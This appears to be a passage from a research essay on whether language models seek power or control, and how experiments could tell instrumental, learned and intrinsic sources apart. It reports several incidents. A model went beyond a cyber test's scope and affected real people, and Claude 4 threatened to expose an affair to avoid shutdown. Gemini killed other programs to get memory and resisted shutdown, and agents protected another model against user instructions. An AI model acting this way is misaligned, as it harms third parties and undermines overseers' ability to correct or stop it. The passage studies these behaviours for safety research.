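In another hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. These results show that a narrow task can be enough to make a model take control of things it shouldn't. They are less useful for detecting an intrinsic interest in control, because the test ends when the model finds the data, and so the model has little opportunity to keep control it no longer needs.

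Task completion doesn't explain everything agents do. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes agents acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. But if a model uses its influence to protect another model, influence is still a means, even though the end is unexpected.

### Language models play Little Alchemy 2

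Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, tested whether language models value having more options when nothing harmful is at stake. They had the models play Little Alchemy 2, the game in which Brändle and colleagues had found that people favour objects they can combine with many others. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

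To separate two reasons for choosing an element, they gave each element two scores. One was higher for elements the player had rarely used:

uncertainty = √[ log(turns so far) ÷ (times used + 1) ]

One score was higher for elements the player had used less. On turn 100, an element the player has never used scores 2.15, while one used nine times scores 0.68. The other score, empowerment, was roughly the number of further elements the player could expect to make with a given element. The researchers then estimated how much each score influenced the players' choices.

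| Player | New elements in 500 turns, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 177 |

Empowerment had almost no influence on the choices of GPT-4o and the two Llama models, which mostly followed uncertainty. Empowerment influenced o1's choices more than it influenced people's. Making the models' output more random increased the influence of uncertainty but not of empowerment. Explicit hints about strategy didn't significantly improve GPT-4o's results.

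Pan and colleagues also examined the internals of the larger Llama model. Features related to uncertainty and to the model's choices were strongest in its first two layers, while the feature most closely related to empowerment was in layer 72. They suggest that the model chooses before it processes empowerment, hence the "too fast" in their title. Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the already small influence of empowerment, so the model apparently made some use of that feature.

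The result for o1 fits an instrumental explanation, because o1 is trained to reason before answering and the game rewards players for finding as many elements as possible. But o1 may not have been looking for options at all. Pan and colleagues predicted whether a player would use an element from its two scores and the turn number, without separately accounting for the chance of immediate success. An element that leads to 83 others works in combination with many elements, so a player who cared only about the next discovery would also use it often. Online guides also list the game's recipes, and o1 may have remembered some of them.

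DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, performed at about the human level. Both reasoning models are now about two years old, so these results may not hold for current ones. A later alchemy game makes it harder to rely on memory by using element names with no relation to real things (*Connect the Dots*, 2026). It also gives the player a particular target and ends when the player makes it. A player who already knows how to make the target has no use for an element that opens up many other combinations. If a model still used turns to make such elements, that would be better evidence of an intrinsic interest in options than anything in the original game.

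### Imitation, role-play and awareness of tests

Language models learn from human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model can reproduce such a story without wanting control or ever having gained anything from it. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that the company says it has eliminated the behaviour in newer models.

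The instructions can also give a model a role, and a model that then seeks power may only be playing that role. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3 Pro had to train a classifier on a computer with only about 200 MB of free memory, and it shut down other programs to free up more. Its written reasoning was about getting the task done, but its instructions had described shutting down rivals as a common way to compete for resources. Another simulation introduced the model as the "supreme arbitrator" of the future of intelligence.

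A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it treats a shutdown as a puzzle to solve. Without a warning, in a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the warning, it complied far more often, but it raised this possibility in 89 percent of the remaining failures. Anthropic tested the effect of such beliefs by editing a transcript from one of the four misconfigured hacking exercises to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely, so its behaviour did not depend entirely on believing it was in a simulation.

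Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve these problems, because the reasoning may have little to do with the model's actions. On turn 200 of the alchemy game, DeepSeek-R1 wrote at length about its past attempts and about promising elements such as "continent", then combined "city" with "water" and got nothing. Pan and colleagues could find an explanation for the choice only at the very end of the reasoning. DeepMind's account of Gemini is more convincing because the team used the model's reasoning to form a hypothesis, then changed the instructions and saw the behaviour change.

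### A test with a useless panel

An experiment to separate the three sources of control-seeking would need to offer control that is sometimes useful and sometimes worthless. Suppose a model manages deliveries in a simulated warehouse and earns 5 points for each of 20 parcels it delivers. The doors open on a fixed schedule, but for 2 points the model can rent a panel that lets it open them at any time. In some jobs, the schedule would make the model miss two parcels, so renting the panel raises its score by 8 points overall. In others, the schedule allows every delivery, so renting the panel only lowers its score from 100 to 98.

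The experimenters would train one copy of the model on jobs where the panel is useful. A yoked copy would do the same jobs without a panel, and its doors would open whenever the first copy had opened them. Both copies would then get jobs where the panel is useless. Before each job, each copy would have to calculate its score with and without the panel, so that the experimenters could exclude runs where the model had misunderstood. If only the first copy rented the panel, its training must have taught it to. If both did, the tendency must have come from somewhere else, perhaps earlier training or human text.

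Next, the experimenters would keep training the first copy on useless panels, with the points as its only reward, until it stopped renting them. Finally, they would give it a different job, such as watering a field, with an unfamiliar valve that was just as useless and also cost 2 points.

| Source of the behaviour | Told that the panel is useless | After training with useless panels | Offered a useless valve |
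|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental subgoal | Doesn't rent it | Doesn't rent it | Doesn't rent it |
| Learned value of the panel | Keeps renting it for a while | Stops | Doesn't rent it, unless it treats the valve like the panel |
| Intrinsic value of control | Rents it if control is worth more than 2 points | Stops | Rents it if control is worth more than 2 points |

Varying the price would measure how strongly the model prefers control, including a mild preference that DeepMind's experiment couldn't detect. Offering the panel for free wouldn't test this, because a careful planner might take it in case the schedule was wrong. The experimenters should also offer, at the same price, a screen that shows the doors but doesn't control them. If the model rents the screen as readily as the panel, it probably has a preference for information or for renting in general.

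The warehouse scenario should not involve AI or shutdown, so that the model has no familiar story to act out, and the useless panels should appear among ordinary jobs, so that they don't look like a test. The hardest explanation to rule out is a learned value that has spread from panels to anything that gives control, because a model with that value would rent the valve too. The experimenters could train the model to stop renting useless valves, then repeat the process with a useless switch and other devices. If the model needed less training to give up each new device, that would suggest that a broad learned value was weakening. But the training might also be weakening an intrinsic drive, since a language model's drives and habits are stored in the same parameters.
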